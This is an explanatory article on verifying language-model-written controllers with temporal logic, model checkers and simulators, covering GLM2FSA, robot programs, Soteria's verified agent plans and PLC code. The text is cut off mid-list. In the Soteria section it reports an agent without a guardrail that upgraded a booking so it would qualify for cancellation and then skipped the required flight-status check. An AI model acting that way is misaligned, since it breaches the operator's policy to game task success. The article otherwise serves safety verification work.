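# Verifying controllers written by language models: temporal specifications, abstract world models and simulators

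## What is needed before a controller can be verified?

A controller is a rule that determines a system's next action from its observations and memory. Thermostats, lifts and self-driving cars all contain controllers, which engineers have traditionally written by hand. Since 2022 researchers have also used language models to produce them. They ask a model for the steps of a task, such as turning right at a traffic light, and a program converts the answer into a small machine that can run. Verifying such a controller means checking it against requirements that don't come from the model's answer.

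Verification requires four things: the controller, a world model, a set of specifications, and a method of deciding whether the controller meets those specifications when it operates in the world model. The world model is whatever stands in for the environment during the check. The specifications are logical formulas that express requirements on behaviour over time. A car at a traffic light can illustrate all four. Two statements describe its surroundings, "green" (the light is green) and "pedestrian" (someone is crossing), and the car has two actions, "stop" and "go".

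Language models can write plausible instructions for almost any task, but with no guarantee that the instructions are correct. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that these models produce plans by statistical pattern matching over training data, not by sound logical inference. A plan can therefore read well and still put its steps in a dangerous order, for instance by opening a data store before checking who is asking. Because a model samples its words, the same question may also produce different steps on the next attempt. Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) warn in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* that models often phrase even a single concept in different ways. Few readers would object to the instruction "Wait until the light is green and nobody is crossing, then go," but it has a fault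 that is easier to see when the instruction is written as an automaton.

### The controller and the world model

The usual form for such a machine is a finite-state automaton. It has finitely many states, including a starting state, and transitions between them. Each transition has a condition and an action. If the condition holds, the machine may perform the action and move to the next state. Yang and colleagues write the automaton as a tuple ⟨Σ, A, Q, q₀, δ⟩, where Σ is the set of possible inputs, A the set of outputs, Q the set of states, q₀ the starting state, and δ a function that equals 1 for transitions that exist and 0 for all others. An atomic proposition is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, and an input is the set of propositions that are true. With two propositions, "green" and "pedestrian", there are four possible inputs: neither is true, only "green" is true,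 only "pedestrian" is true, or both are true.

The instruction about waiting for the light becomes an automaton with two states, "waiting" and "committed". In "waiting", the car performs "go" and moves to "committed" if the light is green and there is no pedestrian; otherwise it performs "stop" and remains in "waiting". In "committed", it performs "go" whatever the input. The instruction includes no step for looking again after setting off, so the automaton has none either. The controller's only memory is its current state, which is why it can respond to the same red light with "stop" in "waiting" and "go" in "committed". Exactly one transition fits each situation in this automaton, but the general definition permits several. The controller may then take any of them, so a check has to allow for every choice.

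World models come in two kinds. An abstract model is a finite transition system, which consists of a set of states, the allowed transitions between them, one or more initial states, and a label on each state listing the propositions true there. The crossing can be modeled with four states, one for each combination of "green" and "pedestrian". If the light can change and people can step out at any moment, any state can follow any state, including itself, which gives sixteen transitions. The model leaves out the car's actions because the light changes regardless of what one car does. Other environments do respond to the controller, so the 2022 definition by Yang and colleagues makes the action an input to the model.

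People write these models from their own expertise or from manuals, and they sometimes make mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the construction with a light that runs from red to green to yellow and back to red, but lists the transitions as green to red, red to yellow and yellow to green, which is the same cycle backwards. The error is harmless in an illustration, but a verification tool would not have caught it, because such a tool takes the model as given.

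The alternative is a high-fidelity simulator, a program that computes the environment's detailed behaviour over time. CARLA, a simulator for autonomous driving, is the most relevant here. Users don't have to list a simulator's states in advance, but they must translate its output at each moment into propositions such as "green" before a formula can apply to it.

### Traces and the operators of temporal logic

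A trace is the recorded sequence of propositions and actions in one run. Here is one that the two-state controller could produce:

| Step | green | pedestrian | action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | stop |
| 1 | no | yes | stop |
| 2 | yes | yes | stop |
| 3 | yes | no | go |
| 4 | yes | no | go |

Ordinary logic can describe any single row of this table. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators that relate a row to the rows after it. The four common operators are "always" (written □ or G), "eventually" (◇ or F), "next" (○ or X) and "until" (U). Their definitions below follow the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026). A temporal formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at step 0.

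"Always green" means that the light is green now and at every later step. It is false at step 0 but true at step 2, because the light is green at steps 2, 3 and 4. "Eventually go" means that the car goes now or at some later step. It is true at step 0 because the car goes at step 3. "Eventually stop" is also true at step 0, because the car stops at that step.

"Next go" is true at a step if "go" is true at the following step, so it is true at step 2 and false at step 1. Step 4 has no following row. LTL was originally defined for infinite sequences, but every recording is finite. For finite sequences, logicians use a variant called LTLf, in which "next go" is false on the last row.

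The remaining operator, "until", joins two statements. "Stop until go" is true at step 0, because the car stops at steps 0, 1 and 2 and goes at step 3. "Pedestrian until go" is false at step 0, because there is no pedestrian and the car is not moving, but it is true at step 1. English speakers may not expect "until" to require that the awaited event happens. On a trace where the light stays red for ever, a car that stops for ever fails "stop until green".

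Specifications come from nesting these operators. The formula □(¬green → ¬go), "always, if the light is not green, the car does not go", holds on the trace above because the car stops at steps 0 and 1, when the light is red, and the light is green at every other step. The formula □(pedestrian → ◇stop), "always, if there is a pedestrian, the car eventually stops", also holds because the car stops at both steps where there is a pedestrian. Both are simplified versions of rules that Yang and colleagues use in the driving study.

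The choice of propositions limits what any formula can express. For example, a car already halfway across the junction when the light changes should arguably keep going. Neither "green" nor "pedestrian" records where the car is, so no formula over these propositions and actions can distinguish this case from running a red light. Distinguishing them requires adding a proposition such as "in junction" to both the vocabulary and the world model.

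### Safety and liveness

The rule about the light is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A finite trace can show that the rule has been violated. If the table gains a row with no green light, no pedestrian and the action "go", the rule is violated, whatever happens in later steps. The two-state controller will produce this row if the light turns red at step 5, because by then it is in "committed".

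The rule about pedestrians is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite trace, such as a recording, can refute it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at step 5 and the car keeps going through step 1,000. It might still stop at step 1,001, which would satisfy the formula for that pedestrian. Only an infinite run in which the car never stops after a pedestrian steps out breaks the rule. In a finite model, such a run can take the form of a loop that repeats forever, and a tool can find that loop.

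The pedestrian formula is therefore a weak traffic rule, because a car that drives past the person and stops three streets later satisfies it. Adding a deadline, for example that the car must stop now or at the next step, gives □(pedestrian → (stop ∨ ○stop)). This is a safety property again, because two rows are enough to show a violation. Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Stop until green" requires that the car stay stopped as long as the light has not yet been green, which is a safety property, and that the light eventually turn green, which is a liveness property. Every property of runs can be split into two such parts.

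Safety properties alone are also easy to meet by doing nothing. A car that performs "stop" forever obeys the rules about the light and pedestrians. A rule that the car eventually goes would exclude it, but no careful controller could satisfy that rule in the four-state model, since the light may stay red forever. The formula therefore needs an assumption: if the light is infinitely often green with no pedestrian present, then the car eventually goes, or □◇(green ∧ ¬pedestrian) → ◇go. The example code in the 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues has this form. For a pedestrian crossing a road, it lists assumptions, including that the flow of cars is not continuous, and then the guarantee that the pedestrian reaches the goal.

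### Proof and observation

Model checking verifies a controller against an abstract model. A model checker, such as NuSMV, determines whether every run of a finite model satisfies a formula, and it doesn't need to check each run separately. The crossing allows 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of labels over five steps and infinitely many over unlimited time, but the controller has two states and the model four, so the product automaton, which describes them running together, has only eight. The tool explores those eight states and the transitions between them. If the formula fails, it returns a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the specification. A two-step run is enough to break the rule about the light. In the first step the car goes when the light is green and the way is clear, and in the second it goes when the light is red.

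The fix is to delete the state "committed" and let the car go only while the light is green and the crossing is clear. The tool can prove that this controller satisfies the rules about the light and about pedestrians in every run of the four-state model. The proof applies only to the model. As Yang and colleagues note, their procedure assumes that every action succeeds when the controller calls for it, but real brakes can fail.

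Checking a controller in a simulator means running it many times, recording a trace of each run and evaluating the formulas on the traces. The result is usually the percentage of traces that satisfy a formula, whereas the model checker returns yes or no. One trace that violates a safety property proves that the property can fail in the simulator, but traces that satisfy it don't prove that it always holds. Suppose, for illustration, that in one simulated run out of 200 the light turns red after the two-state controller has committed itself. A hundred independent runs would miss the fault with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification, the deliberate search for a failing run, is good at finding bugs but offers no guarantee when it finds none. The simulator's advantage is that speed, distance and the timing of the lights can all affect a run, while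 the four-state model contains none of them.

### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists developed temporal specifications for programs. In the 1970s most work on correctness concerned programs that compute a result and halt, but an operating system is supposed to run indefinitely and answer whatever requests arrive. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed reasoning about both kinds of program through the sequences of states they pass through. He reduced the prevailing notions of correctness to "invariance", a property that holds throughout, and "eventuality", the guarantee that one situation will be followed by another. His definition of a system covered programs that move physical objects, and he mentioned robots, but all his examples were ordinary software. The terms "safety" and "liveness" come from Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess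 Programs*, published the same year, which borrowed them from Petri nets, a notation for concurrent processes. According to *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991), Pnueli's logic was built on the single operator "forever", which was too weak to describe programs completely, and later logics added "next", "until" and others.

Pnueli offered axioms and inference rules that a person could use to construct a proof. Model checking, which followed in the early 1980s, automated verification for systems with finitely many states. It became routine for hardware and protocols long before language models existed.

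The application to language models dates from 2022, when Yang and colleagues published GLM2FSA, an algorithm that builds an automaton from a language model's written instructions and passes it to the model checker NuSMV. To the best of their knowledge, it was the first of its kind. The 2023 driving study by Yang and colleagues, from the same group at the University of Texas at Austin, added a simulator as a second way of checking and used the results to train the language model further. By 2026 Dantas and colleagues had collected 38 studies, published since 2022, on specifying, verifying or enforcing rules for the plans of language-model agents. The count is rough, since their own validation found eleven relevant papers that the collection had missed. They report that temporal logic has become the dominant specification language in this work.

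## How does a language model's answer become a controller that a tool can check?

A model checker works on states and transitions, so the language model's answer must first be converted into them. The difficulty depends on the form of the answer. Researchers have asked language models for numbered instructions in English, robot programs, plans in a purpose-built language and industrial control code. English requires the most guesswork, but converting any of these forms loses some information.

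### From numbered steps to states

GLM2FSA, the algorithm that Yang and colleagues published in 2022, begins with a prompt such as "Steps for: cross the road", followed by a "[1]" that GPT-3 continues as a numbered list. With a further prompt, GPT-3 can break any step that is too coarse into substeps. The later stages recognise only a few keywords, such as "if", "wait" and "until", so the researchers changed GPT-3's settings to favour these words over their synonyms.

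The parsing library spaCy then labels each word with its part of speech, reduces it to its base form and pairs each verb with its noun. For example, "Look both ways" becomes "look way". GLM2FSA treats each verb phrase as an action unless a keyword marks it as a condition, and it turns "and", "or" and "not" into logical connectives. Each step becomes one state. The controller starts in the first step's state and, after the last step, enters an extra end state, where it stays and does nothing.

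Here is an instruction for the car at the traffic light:

1. Stop until the light is green.
2. If there is no pedestrian, go.
3. Proceed to step 1.

With "green" and "pedestrian" as the propositions, the rules give this automaton:

| State | Condition | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not green | stop | 1 |
| 1 | green | none | 2 |
| 2 | no pedestrian | go | 3 |
| 2 | pedestrian | none | 2 |
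| 3 | always | none | 1 |

"Until" makes the controller repeat an action while the condition is false, then move on without acting once it is true. "If" makes it act and move on when the condition is true, and otherwise do nothing and stay. "Wait for green, then go" would produce the same two transitions as "if the light is green, go". "Proceed to" is an unconditional jump. A step without a keyword performs its action and moves on regardless of the input.

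This car can go on a red light because the light may change after the car detects green in state 1, and state 2 checks only for pedestrians. The fault is in the instruction, and a faithful translation should keep it so that the tool can find it.

The rule for "if" is less faithful. Suppose the two steps are "If there is a pedestrian, stop" and "Wait for the light to turn green, then go." On an empty road, a driver following the text would skip the first step and leave at the first green light, but the automaton stays in state 1 until a pedestrian appears. A model checker would therefore report that the car may never go. The same rule can also hide a fault. If the second step is just "Go" and the world model contains no pedestrians, a driver following the text would run the red light, but the automaton never reaches that step, so it satisfies the specification that forbids going on red. GLM2FSA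 does have a rule for a step that covers both cases ("If there is a pedestrian, stop. If there is no pedestrian, proceed to step 2"), but the language model has to write both.

Other losses appear in the paper's road-crossing example. GPT-3 wrote "Once the cars have passed, back to [2]", but there is no rule for "once", so the automaton jumps back without any condition. This is harmless only because the previous step already waits for the cars. The automaton must then be translated into NuSMV's input language, and the published listing seems to contain a typo. A pedestrian waiting at a red light moves to state 12, which belongs to the crossing without a light, where crossing depends only on the cars. Under the rule for "wait", the pedestrian should stay in state 22. Nothing in the check forbids the resulting crossing on red, because the formula in the listing requires only that the pedestrian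 arrives, and the model penalises crossing only when a car is coming.

### Matching the vocabulary

A tool treats "car come" and "vehicle approaching" as unrelated propositions, so the result is meaningless if the controller uses one and the specification the other. To prevent this, the 2022 procedure prompts the language model with every pair of verb phrases to check whether they lead to the same effect. If they do, it replaces one with the other throughout. In an example about restarting an internet connection, the controller came from GPT-3 and the world model from the instructions of Spectrum, an internet provider. GPT-3 classified "Disconnect the router's power source" and "Turn off the router" as equivalent because both cut the power. The two phrases are interchangeable for a restart, but not for someone about to open the router and repair it.

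Yang and colleagues were concerned that unmerged synonyms would make a sound controller fail verification. Wrongly merging two phrases is more dangerous, since it can erase a distinction that a rule depends on. Some phrases differ in meaning but are still related. For example, the road-crossing controller uses both "car come" and "car pass", and the researchers had to add an assumption that no car is coming once the cars have passed.

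In their 2023 driving study, Yang and colleagues fix the vocabulary in advance by listing the propositions and actions of the world model. They ask the language model for the steps of a task, then send those steps back with the two lists and ask it to rewrite them in the listed terms. GLM2FSA parses only the rewritten steps.

The second query has to fit every phrase into the lists, even those with no counterpart there. Suppose the first answer contains "Edge forward until you can see past the parked van", and the only actions are "stop" and "go". If "edge forward" becomes "stop", the tool checks a car that stands still. It may well prove that this car never moves while a pedestrian is crossing, but the proof doesn't apply to a car that edges forward. If the phrase becomes "go", the tool may reject a cautious manoeuvre. No proposition describes the van, so the rewritten step must drop it or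 replace it with something else.

The researchers want the trained language model to write steps that it can align correctly and that satisfy the specifications once aligned. They rank answers by how many specifications they satisfy, which measures only the second goal. If the language model drops a dangerous step when it rewrites an answer, that answer can therefore rank above one that it rewrote accurately.

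### From robot programs to automata

Programs avoid part of this problem because they act through functions with fixed names. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) ask a language model for a robot program and convert it into a controller with an algorithm called Exe2FSA. The robot's designer supplies functions that report on the surroundings, functions that make the robot act, and a mapping from function calls to propositions. For an outdoor robot, pedestrian_observed() maps to "pedestrian", velocity_publisher() to "publish velocity" and stop() to "stop".

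An existing parser turns the program into a syntax tree, which shows how the program's parts nest. A loop, for example, has its condition and body as branches. Exe2FSA works through the tree, visiting each node before its branches. When it finds a keyword in an arrangement it recognises, a component called the keyword processor returns a small automaton for that piece of the program. Exe2FSA then joins these automata with unconditional transitions.

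The keyword processor can handle only structures that have a built-in rule. Yang and colleagues give sample rules but don't list the excluded structures, so a user can't tell from the paper whether the processor supports recursion or exception handling, for instance. The tool can't check a program that uses an excluded structure unless someone adds a rule for it.

In their examples, programs that do fit also lose some detail. GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs for turning right at a junction, and the researchers left the variable assignments out of both automata as irrelevant to the specification. The specification was □(pedestrian → ○¬publish velocity), which means that if the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not publish a velocity at the next step. The first program broke this rule because, after stopping for one pedestrian, it set off again without checking for another. The omission does no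 harm here, but a rule about speed would need the assignments back, because "publish velocity" records only that the program sent a speed command, not which speed.

In a second task, an indoor robot fetches a backpack from the lounge. The mapping turns every call of go_to() into "go" and every call of ask() into "ask", whatever the destination or question, so a program that sent the robot to the kitchen would be translated into the same actions. The rule in this example is about asking for help, which the robot may do only when both a person and the backpack are in the room. The check found a case that testing could easily miss, in which someone takes the backpack away and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person to load it without looking to see whether it is still there.

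For a conversion to be faithful, Yang and colleagues require every sequence of calls that the program can make to appear among the traces of the automaton in the abstract model. Extra traces can cause false alarms, but they can't hide a violation of a safety property. The paper's proofs concern the safety of several verified plans that run one after another, and do not establish that Exe2FSA meets this condition.

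### Plans in a checkable language

A language model can also write its plan directly in a language that a verifier accepts. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for software agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as the functions of an airline's booking system.

A plan in Soteria is a guarded transition system. Its states are the stages of a procedure. Each transition performs at most one action, usually a tool call, and has a guard, which is a condition on the data collected so far. Some states end the plan, either with success or with a safe refusal.

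One example plan handles a reservation cancellation. It looks up the booking, computes the hours since the customer made it, and cancels if the number is 24 or less. Otherwise it refuses. The airline's policy also requires checking that none of the flights has already flown, but the plan omits this check. The matching specification requires that before every cancellation, the flown-status tool was called on the same reservation and returned true. He and colleagues write such rules in first-order logic over the list of tool calls, so a rule can compare reservation numbers and results between calls.

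Soteria passes the plan and the rules to Dafny, a program verifier that attempts to prove statements for all possible data. For each state s, the encoding includes a formula Σ(s) that describes all the data that could be present there. Dafny then has three kinds of statement to prove:

- If a transition with guard g calls a tool, Σ(s) ∧ g must imply the tool's precondition.
- The plan must not get stuck. Σ(s) must be satisfiable, and it must imply that at least one guard is true. "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" together cover every case.
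- Every specification must hold at every end state. For this, the encoding logs each relevant call with its step number, arguments and result.

In the faulty plan, the log contains a cancellation but no flown-status check, so the proof fails. The language model then receives the error message and can retry up to eight times in the main experiments. Soteria rejects any plan with a cycle, so it could not accept the traffic-light instruction above, which returns to step 1. Every run of an accepted plan therefore ends, so even a liveness requirement such as "after writing a file, read it back" is definitely violated if it is still unmet at the end of a run.

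In Soteria's standard mode, a language model uses the verified plan only as a guide while carrying out the task, and may choose other tools. If no retry yields a fully verified plan, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified one. Soteria therefore adds a monitor that checks the actual tool calls against the specifications and blocks any call that would violate them.

He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks, using 98 specifications. Of these tasks, 50 involved airline reservations, 114 involved retail orders, and 43 involved files, terminals and documents, selected from the 108 tasks in the Toolathlon benchmark. Four language models attempted the tasks with Soteria, with no guardrail, and with each of three existing guardrail systems. Conformance is the share of tasks without a violation, while success also requires completing the task. In one airline task without a guardrail,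 GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it without the flown-status check, and the benchmark still gave full credit.

With Soteria, every model reached 100% conformance on all three sets of tasks, while no alternative exceeded 93%. The table gives the success rates in percent, with the best alternative's rate in brackets.

| Language model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
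|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 (50.0) | 35.1 (20.2) | 11.6 (2.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 (36.0) | 45.6 (38.6) | 16.3 (2.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 (30.0) | 56.1 (31.6) | 9.3 (4.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 (56.0) | 90.4 (46.5) | 18.6 (11.6) |

The perfect conformance comes from the monitor rather than the proofs. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues added the components one at a time. GPT-5.4-mini's conformance was 74% with an unverified plan, 80% with verification, 80% with reusable sub-plans, and 100% with the monitor. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding figures were 54%, 56%, 58% and 100%. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan at 65 of 68 planning turns, so the violations that remained without the monitor probably arose mostly when the agent departed from its plan. Because the monitor enforces the same formulas that define conformance, conformance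 should be 100% whenever the monitor works.

The gain in success is less certain than it looks in the table. Over five runs on the airline tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini and three retries instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the guardrail system AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks without a guardrail, including those it completed with violations, compared with 18.6% with Soteria.

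The proofs also rely on tool contracts, each of which gives a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and output. A language model drafts the contracts from the tools' documentation, and people review them. The proofs assume the postconditions hold, without examining the tools' code. At run time, Soteria checks each result against the postcondition and aborts the task if the result violates it, because the proof then rests on a false assumption. But a cancellation tool that returned "cancelled" and left the database unchanged would pass this check.

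### From Structured Text to a model checker

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs in a repeating scan cycle. Engineers often program PLCs in Structured Text, a language that resembles Pascal, so a language model that writes Structured Text is writing the controller itself. For the car at the traffic light, the program could be one line: `go := green AND NOT pedestrian`. A transition system can represent each scan as one transition. The inputs take any values that the world model allows, the program computes the outputs, and the variables that keep their values between scans form the controller's memory.

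PLCverif automates this translation. It converts a PLC program, together with requirements that follow set patterns, into input for a model checker such as nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV. Translation can fail. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often PLCverif and nuXmv together give a definite answer on 1,293 programs from the paper's own code generator, which is built on language models.

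| Programs | Number | Properties | Definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floating-point numbers or timers | 916 | 4,653 | 75.7% |
| With floating-point numbers | 345 | 1,845 | 87.0% |
| With timers | 32 | 174 | 0% |

Only 32 programs had timers, but none of their 174 properties received a verdict, mostly because of unsupported patterns and failed translations. Delays are basic to industrial control. For example, a traffic light that must stay green for at least ten seconds needs one. When Tu and colleagues score code generators, they count a property without a verdict as unsatisfied, so the pass rates partly reflect the translator's limits.

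Manufacturers' dialects are another obstacle. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one in Texas) describes how companies extend Structured Text with their own syntax, functions and even firmware-specific rules of execution. A queue for arbitrary data uses pointers on a Beckhoff controller, while the Siemens version needs a proprietary data type and a special instruction to move it. Open-source validation tools such as MATIEC don't support these dialects, so AutoPLC sends its programs to the manufacturers' own programming environments. Those return compiler errors, which concern syntax and types but not behaviour over time. To model-check such a program, an engineer may have to rewrite the unsupported parts, so the checked program would differ from the one that runs in the factory.

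### The object that the verdict describes

The tool's verdict applies to the translated object, whichever route the answer takes. With GLM2FSA, the automaton can run as the controller. A poor rule for translating "if" then changes both what the tool checks and what the car does, so the proof still applies to the car, though not to the instructions that the language model wrote. In the other routes, the object that the tool checks differs from the one that runs. A robot runs its program while the tool checks an automaton, a software agent makes calls that may differ from its verified plan, and a PLC runs code from the manufacturer's compiler. If the translation drops the one branch in which the robot drives at a pedestrian, a proof that the automaton is safe gives no evidence that the robot is safe.

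A faithful translation also goes out of date when someone edits the original. SemaPLC's generator discards all its earlier check results after any change to the program, and it compares the delivered file with the version that last compiled. This ties the results to one file, but a translator can still misrepresent that file. Ruling this out requires a proof that the translator preserves behaviour. It is easier to run the original and the translation on the same inputs and compare their traces, but this can reveal discrepancies only on the inputs tried.

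## How is the controller checked in an abstract model?

A model checker's verdict depends on the controller, which transitions the modeller allowed, and how actions are timed in the tool's input file.

### One state for each combination of propositions

In the driving study, Yang and colleagues build the model from the list of propositions. They create one state for every combination of truth values, giving 2ⁿ states for n propositions. For each ordered pair of states, they add a transition if the environment could pass from the first to the second. They then delete every state that no transition enters or leaves. With the propositions "red", "green" and "yellow", the procedure starts with eight states and 64 ordered pairs. It adds three transitions, which form a cycle, and deletes the five states outside it, such as the one where "green" and "yellow" are both true.

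The driving vocabulary has ten propositions: three about lights, three about cars, three about pedestrians and one about a stop sign. That makes 1,024 states and 1,048,576 candidate transitions, including those from a state to itself. One more proposition would double the states and quadruple the transitions. A person can't judge a million transitions one at a time, so the modeller needs general rules, such as "the left-turn light is never green and flashing at once". Yang and colleagues also mention a conservative alternative, allowing every transition. This model can't omit anything that might happen, but verification takes more computation, and a sound controller can fail because of an event that never occurs.

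The models Yang and colleagues drew are far smaller. The model for the ordinary traffic light has five states, those for the wide median and the roundabout have four each, the one for the left-turn signal has three, and the one for the two-way stop sign has six. They then combined the scenarios into one model of the whole driving system. Some labels in the drawings contain "or", as in "opposite car or pedestrian at left", so each of these covers several of the 1,024 combinations.

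A single transition in the model can change whether a controller passes the check. Yang and colleagues' conference slides present a traffic-light model with two states, "green light" and "not green light", and one transition in each direction. A car that waits for green in this model waits at most one step, so it satisfies "eventually go". If the modeller adds a transition from "not green light" back to itself, the light may never turn green, and the same car fails the specification.

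### The product automaton

The states of the product automaton are all the pairs (p, q) of a state p of the model M and a state q of the controller C. According to the definition that Yang and colleagues give in their appendix, the product can move from (p, q) to (p′, q′) when two things are true:

- The controller has a transition from q to q′ with some action a, and the propositions in p's label satisfy its condition.
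- The model has a transition from p to p′.

The label of this move is λ(p) ∪ a, which combines the propositions true in p with the action, so each action is paired with the observation the controller used to choose it. The controller begins in q₀, but the model may begin in any state.

The action doesn't appear in the second requirement, so nothing the car does can affect the environment. After a right turn, the car faces the same lights and traffic as before, because the model doesn't record the car's position. Yang and colleagues describe the product as showing how the controller's actions change the model's states, which their 2022 definition allowed but their 2023 definition does not.

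The labels along a run form its trace. NuSMV checks whether every trace of the product satisfies the formula Φ, written M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ. The study runs this check once for each of its 15 rules. NuSMV can refute a rule such as "never turn right when a car is coming from the left" by finding a single reachable move whose label contains both "turn right" and "car from left".

The right-turn controller in the next example has six states. Pairing them with the five states of the traffic-light model gives 30 pairs, while using all 1,024 combinations would give 6,144.

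### The right turn

Yang and colleagues asked Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for the steps of turning right at a traffic light. After the second query, which rewrites the answer in the fixed vocabulary, the steps amounted to this:

1. Observe the traffic light.
2. If it is green, go straight.
3. Observe whether a car is coming from the left.
4. If there is no car from the left, check for a pedestrian at the right.
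5. If there is no pedestrian at the right, turn right.

GLM2FSA turned them into the following automaton:

| State | Condition | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | always | observe the light | q₁ |
| q₁ | green | go straight | q₂ |
| q₁ | not green | none | q₁ |
| q₂ | always | observe the left | q₃ |
| q₃ | no car from left | check the right | q₄ |
| q₃ | car from left | none | q₃ |
| q₄ | no pedestrian at right | turn right | q₅ |
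| q₄ | pedestrian at right | none | q₄ |
| q₅ | always | none | q₅ |

NuSMV found that the controller breaks the rule □((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ¬turn right) and returned the counterexample (p₀, q₃), (p₄, q₄), (p₁, q₅). Yang and colleagues explain that the light turns red and a car comes from the left just after the controller has checked or waited for pedestrians. The controller doesn't look left again before it turns.

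The definition of the product determines when the car must arrive for the trace to break the rule. In (p₀, q₃) there is no car from the left, so the controller moves on to the pedestrian check. It chooses the turn in (p₄, q₄), where it checks only that there is no pedestrian at the right. The trace breaks the rule if the car is already there in p₄. If the car first appears in p₁, the definition assigns the turn to the step before, so the trace contains no violation.

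The actions "observe" and "check" do nothing in this automaton, because its input at every step contains all the true propositions, whether or not the controller has just taken one of these actions. The fault is that the condition in q₄ doesn't mention cars, and adding "no car from left" there would fix it.

That omission came partly from the rewriting. The last step of Llama 2's original answer was to turn right if it was safe, and the second query replaced "safe" with "no pedestrian at the right". A driver who followed the original step would presumably count an approaching car as unsafe. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting can introduce mistakes, but they present this counterexample as a fault in the controller and don't trace it to the rewritten step.

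They also argue that a person would hardly notice such a case. That is debatable for a controller with six states, because a reader can compare each action with its condition. The argument is stronger for a large controller, or for one that has to obey 15 rules at once. The rules also overlap, and Yang and colleagues name only the first of those broken here. Turning right with a car coming from the left also breaks □(car from left → ¬(turn left ∨ turn right)), and if the light is red, it breaks a third rule against turning right without a green light.

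After training, the model's answer was to observe the light, check for a car from the left and a pedestrian at the right, and turn if there was neither. The resulting automaton has four states, and a single transition contains both conditions and the turn. By the product's definition, the automaton can't break the right-turn rule in any environment. None of its transitions depends on the colour of the light.

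The appendix describes a left turn with a similar fault. The untrained model's steps were to approach the light, wait for the left-turn light to turn green, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and turn left. In Yang and colleagues' automaton, the turn has the condition "always", so the controller turns even if the light has changed and a car has arrived since the last check. This breaks a rule that permits a left turn without a green left-turn light only if no car is coming from the left, the right or the opposite direction. The trained model's controller turns left only while the left-turn light is green, and Yang and colleagues report that it satisfies all 15 rules.

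### An action that comes one step late

The appendix also contains sample input files for NuSMV. They won't run as printed because one rule uses a variable its module never declares and there is no main module, which NuSMV requires. The verdicts below on these files come from working through them by hand. Yang and colleagues may have used different files for their results.

The module for the trained right-turn controller declares nine true-or-false variables for the environment and a variable called `action` with four possible values: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. At the first step, `action` is "stop". If there is no car from the left and no pedestrian at the right, `next(action)` is "turn right", and otherwise it is "stop". In NuSMV, `next` refers to the following step, so the car looks at one step and acts at the next. The module doesn't restrict the nine environment variables,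 which means that each may take any value at any step. NuSMV could therefore return this run:

| Step | Car from left | Pedestrian at right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | stop |
| 1 | yes | no | turn right |

The trained controller breaks the right-turn rule at step 1. The same controller passes under the product's definition, because that definition assigns the turn to step 0, when the road was clear.

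A delay is more realistic in one respect, since a real car needs time to react. But if a car may appear from the left at any step, it may appear in the same step as the controller turns right, so a controller that reacts one step late can satisfy the rule only by never turning right. The modeller can solve this by changing the environment so that every approaching car is visible at least one step before it reaches the junction, or by changing the rule to allow for the delay: □((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ○¬turn right). The module satisfies the changed rule because it always outputs "stop" in the step after a car or a pedestrian is present.

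In the 2024 study of robot programs, Yang and colleagues wrote most of their rules, including the one about pedestrians, in this second form. Their product automaton attaches actions to the controller's states instead of its transitions, so an action appears one step after the observation that led to it. But the rule that the robot may ask for help only when the person and the backpack are present has no "next". In a model where any state can follow any other, the backpack can disappear between the check and the question, and then even a robot that checks immediately before asking breaks the rule. They report that one of their plans passes, which suggests that their conversion recorded the check and the question in the same step.

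The left turn can be used to test which timing produced the driving study's verdicts. In the sample files, both the untrained and the trained controller choose a left turn only when the left-turn light is green. If the action belongs to the same step as the observation, neither controller turns without a green light, so both satisfy the rule that the untrained one reportedly breaks. If the action comes one step later, both break the rule, because the light can change and a car can arrive in the meantime. Neither timing reproduces the reported difference between the two controllers. The automata drawn in the appendix do reproduce it when the product is built according to its definition, so the reported verdicts probably didn't come from the sample files.

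A missing pair of brackets has a similar effect. In the main text, Yang and colleagues write the right-turn rule as □¬turn right ∨ ¬(car from left ∨ pedestrian at right). By the usual conventions, □ applies only to "¬turn right", so the formula requires either that the car never turns right or that the road is clear at the first step. The trained controller would fail on a run that began with a car coming from the left if it waited for that car to pass and then turned right. The untrained controller would pass on any run that began with a clear road, including one where it later turned in front of a car. The appendix places the brackets correctly.

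### Silent steps and endless waiting

Many transitions in these automata have no action, such as those that repeat while the controller waits or after it has finished. Two of the 15 rules show why it matters whether an empty step counts as stopping:

- □(stop ∨ go straight ∨ turn left ∨ turn right), "always some action"
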